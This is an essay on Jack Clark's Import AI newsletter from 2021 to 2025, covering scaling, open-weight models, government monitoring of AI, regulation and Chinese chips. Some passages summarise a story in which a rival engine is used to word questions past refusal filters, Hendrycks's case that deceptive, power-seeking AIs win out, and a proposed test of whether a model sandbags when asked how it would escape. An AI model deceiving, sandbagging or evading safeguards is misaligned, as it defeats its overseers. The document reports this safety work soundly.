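# Import AI since 2021: Jack Clark's newsletter in his years at Anthropic

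## What Import AI is and how it changed hands from OpenAI to Anthropic, 2021–2022

Import AI is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research and the politics around it. Jack Clark has written it since 2016, at first while he worked for OpenAI and since 2021 as a co-founder of Anthropic. A typical issue summarises half a dozen new papers or company announcements, with a paragraph on why each one matters, and closes with a very short science fiction story. It comes out roughly weekly, though Clark published only nine issues in the nineteen weeks after 11 April 2022.

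Clark came to AI as a reporter. He covered distributed systems (software that runs across many machines at once) for The Register, a technology news site, and then neural networks for Bloomberg. On the newsletter's Substack page, he says he was the world's only reporter on each beat at the time. His former Bloomberg editor wrote in Entrepreneur about trying and failing to keep him there. The editor also recalled that Clark, whenever asked how to find better AI stories, said to read the research papers. Import AI still works in much the same way. Clark spent over four years at OpenAI, where he worked on strategy and communications and then became policy director.

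Clark left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei, who had led research there, left that December, according to Longterm Wiki, and a forum thread titled *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* tracked other departures. Clark and Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, announced their exits on Twitter. A later commenter in the thread wrote that 90% of the people listed were by then working at Anthropic. Anthropic launched publicly in 2021, and by August Clark had signed a policy paper with an Anthropic address.

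Clark kept the newsletter when he changed employers. Its author pages now list his Anthropic affiliation near the top, but individual issues did not always include it. In April 2022, Clark listed Anthropic among several new AI safety companies without adding that he had co-founded it. A year later, in *Import AI 320*, he mentioned in passing that he worked there.

Import AI's readership has grown a good deal. A biography from Clark's OpenAI years, still on the OECD page *Jack Clark*, lists "more than ten thousand experts" as readers. Import AI's "About" page, which dates from 2024 or later, lists 70,000 readers a week, and ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, which carries his 2026 job title, lists more than 100,000. These figures come from biographies and are presumably Clark's own, so I would not compute a growth rate from them.

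### One issue taken apart

Clark's *Import AI 291* (11 April 2022) is a typical issue. It opens with six items: a set of 3D objects for training robots, a corpus of 912,568 Hindi legal documents, five datasets for poorer countries, a Google language model, a new safety company, and a Google robot. It then runs a guest column on AI ethics by Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, followed by the story.

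The language model was PaLM. Under the headline, Clark joked that the scaling would continue until Google ran out of chips. PaLM had 540 billion parameters (the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training), ten billion more than Microsoft and Nvidia's largest model. Google trained it on 6,144 of its own AI chips. Clark reported sudden improvements in reasoning and reading comprehension, some of them from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out its steps along with the answer. He added that a smaller model with more training data might have done better still. In his own commentary, under "Why this matters", Clark noted that PaLM's scores on a deliberately hard set of tests were still rising with model size, said nobody knew where the limits were, and finished: "The future is going to be very strange, and it's arriving very quickly."

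An AI system narrates the story that closes the issue. On orders from above, it guides a damaged robot into a fire at a nuclear plant until the robot's sensors die and the narrator can no longer perceive anything. Under "Things that inspired this story", Clark named the Google robot he had covered a few items earlier.

PaLM was what people now call a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time and very expensive to train. Developers were willing to pay because of scaling laws, the measured tendency of a language model's prediction errors to shrink along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Small experiments can therefore give a rough forecast of how a large model will perform.

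The caveat about data came from DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, and Clark (2022) had explained it the week before in *Import AI 290*. The computation in a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and read about 300 billion tokens. Its new one, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion. The products are about 8.4 × 10²² and 9.8 × 10²², so the two models took about the same amount of computation to train, but Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues) concluded that the large models of the day were "significantly undertrained".

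### How the judgements of 2022 have aged

Clark wrote on 5 April 2022 that the Chinchilla result would change how most developers of large models approached training, and it did. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which seemed like a lot at the time. In a November 2024 passage that the programmer Simon Willison saved on his blog, Clark put the training data of Facebook's Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens and that of a Chinese coding model at about 23 trillion.

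Clark's general enthusiasm for scale needs slight qualification. The Google robot in issue 291 used a language model to propose actions, while the robot's own training estimated which of them were physically possible. It planned correctly about 70% of the time and carried out the plan 61% of the time. By August Google had replaced the robot's 137-billion-parameter language model with PaLM, and the figures rose to 84% and 74%. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 300*, presented this as a case of "bigger is better". But PaLM also had a broader and better dataset, which Google's researchers pointed to, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from size. The larger bet on scale still looks sound, though Clark himself amended it in December 2024, adding that bigger models alone were by then gaining less on hard tests and that progress was also coming from the computing power a model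 uses while answering.

I think Clark made his best prediction of the year in the same August issue. OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, with filters on what people could ask for. Google had built a rival but not released it. Then Stability.ai trained a similar model, Stable Diffusion, on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia chips and began giving academics the weights, or trained parameters, with a public release to follow. Publishing the weights makes a model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it, including its filters. Clark called this "libertarian AI" and argued that restricting a model gives somebody a reason to build one without the restriction. By early December, Apple's engineers were tuning Stable Diffusion to run on Apple laptops. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, the startup Together released an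 open imitation of it, and Facebook's LLaMA language models, whose weights had leaked online, were running on a MacBook.

Clark's *Import AI 312* (13 December 2022) gives ChatGPT surprisingly little prominence, two weeks after the chatbot's release. It comes second, below a McKinsey survey on corporate AI spending, in an item about StackOverflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The site had banned ChatGPT's answers because thousands had arrived, many wrong in ways that only an expert would spot, and the volunteers could not keep up. Clark expected a lot more of this pollution, but he also thought that such systems might outdo people "in a few years". Later issues allow a rough check. In autumn 2026, issue 481 covered a benchmark with a far harder job than answering StackOverflow questions, in which an AI agent gets some money and has to train models for 21 different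 tasks. With $200, a human researcher gained 66.1 points and the best AI system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, gained 58.8.

One prediction in issue 311 has aged badly. Just before the ChatGPT item, Clark announced that "AI centralization just got less likely". Together had trained GPT-JT, a language model with six billion parameters, on chips in different places connected by slow internet links. If groups could pool ordinary machines this way, they might catch up with companies that own supercomputers. Clark said it was much less clear whether the method would work for large models. The item also noted that GPT-JT was a fork of an existing model, which was another reason for doubt, because the scattered machines had adapted something that already worked. By March Clark was describing the job as fine-tuning. Nearly four years later, in *Import AI 482* (November 2026), he wrote that the dominant models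 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and "a tiny handful of other companies".

### Government monitoring of AI

Clark describes the purpose of Import AI as making a fast-moving technical world "legible" and so narrowing the gap between what insiders know and what everyone else knows. In August 2021, he and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk developed the same idea into a policy proposal. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that governments manage the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic counts, but learn about AI by occasionally consulting experts. It argues that this is too slow, because companies deploy technologies such as face recognition before officials discover the problems.

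Whittlestone and Clark's remedy combines measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, with monitoring, which means repeating the measurement to detect changes. They wanted to apply both to AI systems already in use and to AI research. Some systems in use had already been audited. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial face-analysis products performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and a year later NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large demographic differences. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously rather than from occasional audits. For research, they wanted to track which fields attract papers, how fast scores on standard tests are rising, and how much data, money and computing power the work uses.

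They wanted governments to do the central work themselves. Officials would set the questions and hold the core data, and could contract parts of the job out to universities or companies. A state with this kind of monitoring system could check whether products comply with the law, even after updates. It could publish rankings of the fairest or most energy-efficient systems, compare its research base with other countries', and aim its funding better. Knowing who is using a great deal of computing power would also give it some early warning of who is about to have a very capable model, because scaling laws tie a language model's abilities to the computing power used to train it.

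I find the early-warning part the weakest because Whittlestone and Clark say in a footnote that governments should see only what an ordinary customer could see, with no privileged access to a company's internal information. (Elsewhere they allow some confidential sharing about security threats.) But a customer cannot see a training run or a model that a company keeps in-house. Later proposals ask for more. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, plus protection for whistleblowers, and warns that the standard tests often miss the capabilities that matter. Governments still needed the advice five years later, which suggests that the original had limited effect, though the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) also explored how governments might do such monitoring.

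Clark continued to argue for the idea. He wrote a book chapter on it, *Information Markets and AI Development* (2023), and in 2024 he still stood by the version in OpenAI's 2019 paper on its GPT-2 model. In the newsletter he mostly makes the case through examples. He put NIST's attempt to measure bias in AI in the headline of *Import AI 289*. The 2021 paper had suggested, as a pilot project, competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems. Issue 312 covers such contests, run by Chinese universities and companies on deepfakes, self-driving cars and face recognition, with between 96 and 178 teams in each. Clark predicted that most nations would end up holding them. In issue 290 he did a little monitoring by hand. He went through the author list of a Chinese position paper on very large models and noticed that the academics with Western affiliations had an asterisk crediting the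 work to the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He took the paper as a statement of intent.

### Tech Tales

The stories at the end, which Clark calls Tech Tales, are usually a page or less and often written as memoirs from a later decade. They let him follow a research result much further than he could in a summary.

Clark's short story "Prediction Wars", published in *Import AI 337* on 21 August 2023, is about a firm whose software forecasts retail sales from data such as satellite pictures of car parks. The staff ask the software to predict what would improve its own performance. At first it gives obvious answers, such as more data and more computing power. A few generations later it suggests engineering changes that work, though nobody at the firm understands them. Outsiders then start asking it how to build their own systems. The firm trains filters to refuse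 these questions, but someone uses a rival prediction engine to word questions that get past them. Improved engines soon appear all over the world, and havoc follows. The story combines a fear of AI that improves AI with a fear of secrets that leak. Clark lists his inspirations as AI systems "used to improve other AI systems" and jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safeguards. In the essay that opens the same issue, he discusses some of these concerns directly, asking whether a few large players or many small ones should develop AI, and admits to being confused.

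The November 2026 story, in issue 482, is set in 2033. Under a treaty called the Sentience Accords (a name also used in a March 2023 story), machines may not use anything they invent until humans can fully explain it. The inventions have become so strange that specialists in "machine hermeneutics", the interpretation of machine science, now learn by walking through buildings that machines and people construct to convey the ideas. The narrator once walked six miles of windy corridor to grasp the path of plasma through a fusion reactor. The latest building explains something called the Upgrade Device, and the visitors begin to suspect that it is also teaching them to think like its makers. Clark dramatises a weakness in human oversight, since the people who check the machines must first learn from them and may be changed by the learning. In a note on the story's inspiration, he points to the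 many mathematics papers machines produced in 2026, and guesses that people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding them than the machines spent writing them.

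## GPT-4, extinction risk and doubts about strict regulation, 2023–2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, in March 2023, and Clark covered it the same week in *Import AI 321*. He said he rarely wrote about OpenAI's releases, partly because he used to work there and partly because they already got enough publicity. He briefly described GPT-4 as bigger than its predecessors, able to take in images, and much better at tests known to be hard. OpenAI did not disclose how much data or computing power it had used.

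Clark was more interested in who controlled GPT-4, which he called a "political artifact". One company held the weights and ran the model on its own machines, and it could restrict or cut off everyone else's API access. Clark expected GPT-4 to affect economic life generally, as ChatGPT had already affected schools. He compared it to a refinery owned by one of the early oil giants. Those companies' power eventually led to antitrust action, and he expected a similar political backlash against AI.

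The issue's headline also includes the phrase "giving away democracy to AGI companies", meaning companies that want to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work humans do. That item covers an essay by James Phillips, a former science adviser to the British prime minister. Phillips calculated that the UK public sector had fewer than 1,000 top-grade AI chips for all of science, while one Californian laboratory was using at least 25 times as many to train a single model. He wanted the state to buy a comparable supercomputer and set up its own elite laboratory, which Clark found sensible. Clark argued that when private groups acquire "hard power", the result is either a messy revolution or a wild overreaction by the state. He gave no cases, and his own comparison with oil suggests a milder outcome, since the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911 without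 a revolution. The issue does not mention Anthropic, which was one of the companies acquiring this power and had released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4.

Clark also warned of a "capability overhang", meaning that a new model can do more than anyone, including its developer, has yet discovered. Nobody can therefore list all the possible misuses at launch, and a safety test before release measures the least that a model can do. SciBench, a test that Clark (2023) covered that July in *Import AI 335*, illustrates how large the gap can be. It consists of 695 college-level science problems, mostly without multiple-choice answers. GPT-4 scored 16.81% on the main set when asked directly, and 35.80% when the researchers had it write out its reasoning and use outside software.

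The refinery comparison has a weakness, because customers can't copy a refinery by studying its petrol, but they can train an imitation of a model on its answers. Elsewhere in issue 321, Clark described how Stanford researchers had done this. They paid OpenAI about $500 for examples of an older model's answers and spent another $100 training a small version of Facebook's LLaMA on them. In a blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and OpenAI's won 89. Clark noted that the resemblance might be superficial, though Alpaca did pass his personal test question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competitors, but he pointed out that criminals don't care about terms of service.

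### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In late March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in work on the most advanced AI. Axios (2023) reported on 30 March that the letter, whose first signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was dividing AI's critics as well as the industry. Clark (2023) did not mention it in *Import AI 323*, published four days later.

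He instead covered a bleaker paper, in which Dan Hendrycks, a researcher known for his tests of AI systems, argued that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Hendrycks expected competition to lead companies and states to hand more and more work to the most effective AI agents, which would often be those that deceive and seek power. Once AI systems also designed their successors, humans would lose their influence over the next generation's goals. Hendrycks added that selection had already favoured less transparent systems. Engineers could read the rules in the chess computer Deep Blue, but they can't read a modern neural network in the same way.

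Clark spent much of the item vouching for Hendrycks. He insisted that Hendrycks was "not a crank" and said the simplest explanation for such a long and easily mocked paper was that its author was afraid. That is a reasonable argument for Hendrycks's sincerity, but it does little to show whether the selection argument is right, which depends on things like how much control developers keep over the traits they select for.

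In *Import AI 332*, Clark (2023) reported that more than 200 researchers and entrepreneurs, including the heads of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, had signed the extinction statement of May 2023. The statement, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, is a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Some critics called it marketing. Clark conceded that they might be right but found this hard to reconcile with the effect of such statements, which is to attract government attention and slow the industry down. He could not imagine oil or tobacco executives signing something similar about their own products.

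The tobacco comparison helps Clark less than it seems to. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave a US agency power over cigarettes, and its rivals complained that the law would protect the market leader. A company can want regulation and still benefit from it. This would be regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes the rules to suit itself, and Clark himself was warning about it within a month.

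He had not signed the statement. He told readers that Anthropic's senior leaders had already made the company's view clear by signing, and that he preferred to write about such things rather than sign them.

### A warning about "wireheaded" governments

The warning appears in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023), a separate essay on the newsletter's site dated 5 July. Clark wrote that, by default, companies would "'wirehead' governments and do mass regulatory capture" while building ever more advanced systems. Wireheading an animal means stimulating the reward centres of its brain directly, so that it feels satisfied without having achieved anything. Clark presumably meant that companies would keep officials content while the real decisions moved elsewhere. He wrote the essay on paternity leave and said twice that it might not match Anthropic's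 institutional view.

The British government had just set up the taskforce and was planning an international summit on AI safety. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 333*, had predicted that Britain could be "extraordinarily influential" by trying things out quickly and letting larger powers copy what worked. In the essay, his top priority was for the taskforce to be able to run any leading model itself, so that it could check claims by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He then wanted it to develop tests for dangerous misuse and for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In one suggested test, the taskforce would ask a model how it might escape its closed environment and look for signs that it was deliberately answering badly. Clark put grants last because he thought they make officials feel effective but often achieve little.

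Clark's staffing plan totals 15 to 20 people, most of them engineers or researchers. He thought officials without technical staff would end up believing whatever the industry told them. He also wanted officials to find out how hard the testing is. He compared testing to the scene in *The Simpsons* where Sideshow Bob keeps stepping on rakes, and said policymakers regularly assumed good tests of fairness or bioweapons risk already existed.

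Few such tests existed. Governments could not require them until someone wrote them, but without a legal requirement there was little reason to do so. In issue 332 Clark hoped that new organisations such as Apollo Research, which set out to test models for deception, would break this deadlock. Two weeks earlier, in *Import AI 331*, Clark (2023) had covered a paper proposing that developers test for "extreme risks" by checking first whether a model has dangerous abilities and then how likely it is to use them. He identified himself as its Anthropic co-author.

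All this was the monitoring idea of 2021 with far more access to the models. Clark's larger aim was a "public option" for superintelligence, by which he meant that the public, academics and governments would have a real say in how companies deploy it, not that the state would run it. The taskforce came close to the plan. It became the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and a year later the institute and its US counterpart published tests of a new Claude model that they had run before its release. Anthropic still decided whether to release the model, so the public's say remained small.

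On 18 July 2023 Clark made a similar argument to the UN Security Council, at its first meeting on AI. He told the members that they could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies, and that governments needed their own ability to test what the systems could do. Issue 335 of Import AI, published thirteen days later, does not mention the briefing.

### Why he was confused

In "Why I am confused about AI", the essay that opens issue 337 (August 2023), Clark extended this unease to AI safety itself. He first asked how many AI developers there should be. People who worry most about accidents and misuse tend to want few, because a few are easier to watch, while those who fear concentrated power want many. Clark worried about both. He thought safety techniques were "juvenile" compared with what the models could do, and he had spent the spring warning about private companies with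 the power of states.

Clark then asked whether AI safety had become a cause whose ends justify any means. Someone who is confident that AI will soon kill everyone may accept very authoritarian restrictions, or even the bombing of data centres. Clark could see the logic if the premise was true. He kept asking himself whether there was a way to make AI safer "without making profound sacrifices on access or inclusivity", but did not claim to have found one.

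His third question was about enforcement. Many governance proposals assume that powerful AI needs a vast cluster of chips, which officials can find and inspect. Clark doubted this would stay true for long, since training on scattered machines was improving and adapting an existing model was already cheap. In issue 331 he had covered QLoRA, a method from the University of Washington that cut the memory needed to adapt a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, mainly by storing each of the model's weights in four bits instead of the usual sixteen. Adapting a model can also remove its safeguards, and a single high-end chip was now enough to do it.

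Clark also asked in the essay whether developers already had all the techniques they needed, or whether some new design would upset everyone's plans. He asked whether the wish for an orderly AI industry was just a matter of taste, given that eccentrics have driven much of the history of science, and how much permission developers should need from society before changing it irrevocably. He said his own influence made him uneasy, and wrote that frightening things often start with a small group deciding how the world should work. But he also thought something had to be done, because spreading such powerful systems with few controls would cause chaos.

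Clark had mixed views of the open-weight releases of 2023. When Facebook released the weights of Llama 2 in July, he praised the company for testing its belief in openness. But Facebook had also given up every control that an API provides, and he compared the effect on the internet to climate change, with one rich company altering an atmosphere that everybody shares. At the end of the year, in *Import AI 353*, he welcomed a free Facebook model that screens other models' outputs for violence and other harmful material. In the previous issue, he had covered software that split a small language model across four mobile phones, and concluded that AI might become "functionally ungovernable". The largest model in that experiment had three billion parameters, so the result gives little reason to think that phones could run a frontier model.

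### GPT-2, five years on

By June 2024 the confusion had turned into scepticism about strict regulation. In *Import AI 375*, Clark returned to GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 while he worked there. It had 1.5 billion parameters and set records on seven of the eight tasks OpenAI tried, without special training for any of them. OpenAI published a blog post about the model's dangers and at first released only part of the technology. Many outsiders saw this as marketing or naivety.

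In the blog post, OpenAI had predicted writing assistants, better chatbots and better translation, as well as fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. Clark judged five years later that all of it had happened, though mostly with much better models and less severely than he had expected. OpenAI had not foreseen the use he now considered most disruptive, churning out low-grade text to make money online. It had also imagined misuse by an "evil OpenAI", a group as skilled as itself, but few such groups exist, and abuse became common only when products like ChatGPT made the technology easy to use.

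Clark blamed some of the failure on thin evidence. OpenAI had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had run no experiment on impersonation. He also suspected that the cautious release had backfired, because rivals rushed to build open versions and prove OpenAI wrong. He offered no way to check this, and some rivals might have built their models anyway.

The essay starts from a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, which Clark doubled to $100,000 to be conservative. He estimated the 2024 cost at $250 and doubled that to $500, so the cost fell two-hundredfold either way. He concluded that "you cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in five years. This is a good argument against trying to restrict access to GPT-2 permanently. It is weaker against rules for frontier models, because their training costs were rising over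 the same years, and a few years' delay may be worth having if defenders use the time.

Clark's other main argument was that governments rarely give up powers, so whatever powers they get over AI today are the minimum they will have later. He also argued that proposals tend to give regulators more power when the risk is more frightening. On these grounds he was "increasingly at odds" with licences for AI developers, rules that make large open models harder to deploy, a worldwide halt to development, and new bureaucracies that companies must satisfy before deployment. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appears to have discouraged reactor building. He also objected to using "safety" to justify oversight when the risks had not been measured.

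Governments do sometimes give up regulatory powers. The US Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and later closed the agency that had set their fares and routes. Waiting to regulate can also have irreversible results, as Clark had recognised when he wrote about Llama 2. If a government holds back for fear of creating permanent powers, developers may publish model weights that nobody can recall.

Clark still supported government monitoring of AI, an idea he had held since 2019. It seemed to him useful in every future, whereas a licensing system depends on one particular forecast. He also still believed in the risks. In the same issue he answered an essay by Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, who had called AGI doom a myth partly because machines do not evolve. Clark replied that AI systems might come to improve themselves at machine speed, too fast for human oversight, and that nothing about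 the technology rules this out. He attached a large caveat to his doubts about strict regulation, writing that "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary if models kept gaining abilities as they grew. He did not say what evidence would persuade him that such actions were needed.

### MIRI's shutdown and California's bill

Two issues later, Clark discussed a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), home of the AI safety veteran Eliezer Yudkowsky, for major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believes that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, and that politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand this. Clark had just rejected a worldwide halt in *Import AI 377*, but he did not repeat his objection. He congratulated MIRI on its clarity, said its people had thought about the problem for decades, and promised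 to write something "similarly blunt" about his own position. His reply is thin, and it leaves open whether he thought MIRI was wrong about the danger or only about the remedy.

Meanwhile, California was debating a milder measure, Senate Bill 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The final version also required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers. If costs fell at the rate Clark calculated for GPT-2, reproducing a $100 million model five years later would cost about $500,000, so the bill would have covered the original developer but not those who reproduced the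 model then.

Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July 2024 that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed new agency, reduce enforcement before a catastrophe, and penalise companies if one happened. After lawmakers made many of the changes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025.

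The July letter expresses a dislike of new bureaucracies that Clark shared. In his GPT-2 essay and issue 377, Clark opposed licences in general but did not mention the California bill, so they don't show what he thought of it. The bill had passed the state senate in May and was still before the legislature when both issues appeared.

### Had scaling stalled?

His caveat about regulation depended on whether models would keep improving. In November 2024, The Information and Reuters raised doubts about this, reporting that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains from larger training runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scale, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had levelled off.

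In September, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a different kind of model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Longer reasoning takes more computing power and tends to give better answers. o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

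In late 2023, Clark had covered a simpler method related to this training. DeepMind had a model write many solutions to mathematics and programming problems, kept the ones that an automatic check marked correct, and trained the model on those. Clark saw that if this kept working, developers could turn computing power into training data. He also saw that the method needs problems with answers a computer can check, and that on the programming problems repeated rounds eventually made the model worse.

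Issue 377 also covered ARC, a set of visual puzzles that humans find easy. The solver has to work out a rule from a couple of examples and apply it to a new pattern. The best score had risen only from 20% in 2019 to 34%, while scores on supposedly harder tests had risen sharply. Clark called this "a bit of a wrinkle" in the idea that scaling alone would lead to better-than-human general performance. In December OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC within the test's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The organisers' rough estimate for humans was 85%.

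Clark wrote in the newsletter that month that o3 meant AI would progress faster in 2025 than in 2024, because longer reasoning now added to the gains from larger models. He added that costs would be harder to predict, since a difficult question might take far more computing power than an easy one. Progress in mathematics, at least, fit his forecast. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

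## China, state and federal law, and the dispute with David Sacks, 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. According to Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, R1 performed about as well as o1 at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost $589 billion of its market value. The same day, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 397* that AI proliferation was now "guaranteed".

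Clark thought people were missing the most important part of DeepSeek's paper, the use of a strong reasoning model's output to train smaller models. DeepSeek had begun with V3, its general model of about 700 billion parameters. It trained V3 on a small set of long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems with clear answers. DeepSeek used the improved model to generate new training examples, added material on writing and other general skills, and trained V3 again on the combined data. It then used 800,000 such samples to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, which Alibaba and Facebook had published. With no reinforcement learning of their own, the best of these came close to OpenAI's o1-mini in programming contests and beat it on a mathematics test.

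OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, which made this sort of copying harder. Anyone who could run R1 could now produce the samples themselves. Clark called the release a "one-way ratchet" and concluded that controlling AI would have required controlling the platforms that serve models, as well as chips and electricity, and that it was already too late.

Clark was right that nobody can recall R1. But the recipe needs a strong model to start from, and somebody has to pay for that model. He included this condition, in brackets, in a subheading that said making a very powerful model is "kind of easy" if you already have a good one. Training a model to copy another model's reasoning also does little to get it past that model, so R1 spread the abilities of early 2025 models, not those of later ones.

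This matters for export controls, the US rules that since 2022 have restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Clark did not discuss them in the DeepSeek item. Five months later, testifying for Anthropic before the House select committee on China, he asked Congress to strengthen them. His testimony is compatible with the DeepSeek item if the controls are meant to slow China in building and running the largest models, because chips are still scarce even when the methods are widely known. It is harder to reconcile with his remark that R1 had made "all these forms of control" moot.

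R1 prompted debate over whether the export controls had failed. DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on V3's final training run, using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the US rules. Just Security noted that this figure excludes hardware, staff and preliminary experiments, and calculated that a GPT-4-level run should by then have cost about $3 million, because better algorithms alone tend to halve training costs every eight months. AEI's *DeepSeek's AI Breakthroughs Don't Change the Fundamentals but They Are a Warning* went further and argued that DeepSeek's workarounds prove the restrictions are working. This argument is weak, because a failure by DeepSeek would have proved the same thing. Better evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

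### Huawei's chips

Clark had been covering Chinese attempts to do without American technology for years. In April 2021 he wrote about Huawei's first Pangu model, an imitation of GPT-3. In issue 409 (2025), he covered Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei trained on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. (He gave the training data as 12.3 trillion tokens, apparently a slip for 13.2 trillion, the sum of the three stages he listed.) Pangu Ultra beat DeepSeek's V3 on some tests but tied with or lost to it on several of the most widely used ones. Clark judged it good but not world-leading, and saw it as the top layer of an "increasingly indigenous stack" of Chinese chips, software and models.

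He cautioned that Huawei designs the Ascend chips but uses foreign components, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, was rumoured to have manufactured them. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, had found TSMC silicon in an Ascend product, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Pangu Ultra therefore shows that Huawei can train a large model without Nvidia, but not that China can make the chips in volume by itself. If Huawei got the silicon through a middleman, that suggests the US rules were poorly enforced.

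By November 2026, Chinese researchers were also working on software for Chinese chips. In issue 482, Clark covered *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute for AI agents that write kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. It contains 48 working kernels from real language-model workloads, and an agent has to make each one run faster on an Ascend chip without breaking it. Clark called such software an ingredient for China's own recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and a way for Chinese chips to close the gap with Western ones.

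The benchmark suggests that the controls are limiting China's access to chips, since Chinese researchers would have less reason to work so hard on Huawei's chips if they could buy Nvidia's best. It also suggests that the restriction may hurt China less over time. But the researchers tested agents on only 17 of the tasks, which proved challenging, and Western engineers can use AI to speed up their own chips too. Anthropic's Opus 5 performed best in the tests. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled organisations from its services in September 2025, and Clark did not discuss how the Shenzhen researchers came to be using the model.

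Clark also continued to follow training across scattered machines, which had made him doubt chip-based rules in 2023. He had predicted a distributed training run of a model with 30 billion parameters by April 2025, and in issue 409 he counted this as confirmed because the startup Prime Intellect had just begun one with 32 billion. But as with GPT-JT in 2022, the machines were adapting an existing model, in this case one of Alibaba's.

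### Asking politicians to prevent the end of the world

A week later, in *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) published "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult". Eschatology is the study of the end of the world, and Clark was writing about the many people who go into AI policy because they believe AI could end it. He thought they often don't realise how crazy they sound.

The essay describes an imaginary senior official who spends the morning dealing with war in Europe, possible inflation, tension with China and intelligence about planned attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells the official that "something akin to god" is coming in two years and everyone will die unless the official acts now. The official asks other experts. Some say AI is hype, some say it is important but the government should leave it alone, and some agree that it will probably kill everyone.

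Every available policy then has a drawback. Export controls take money from a very large industry and worsen relations with other countries. A new testing institute needs staff whom other departments want. Voluntary commitments require negotiating with companies that have more people and better information, and the official who gets them will be accused of corporate capture. Legislation uses a great deal of political capital, and companies will fight it or try to shape it to their advantage. If it all works, the official has prevented a disaster that most people never expected. The young visitor responds that these were the minimum steps, and that the danger has grown in the meantime.

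This is a fair account of why governments do so little, and Clark said he did not mean it as an excuse. Oddly, though, he described company lobbyists from an official's point of view without mentioning that he ran policy at one of the companies. The essay also ties AI policy very closely to extinction, but an official can want to test whether models can help with weapons without having any view on superintelligence.

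Later in the same issue, Clark described evidence of that more ordinary kind. Researchers had written 322 questions about practical virology, such as how to fix a procedure that yields too little virus. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Clark concluded that "we should be sweating nervously". The comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers had removed any question that more than two thirds of the experts who tried it answered correctly.

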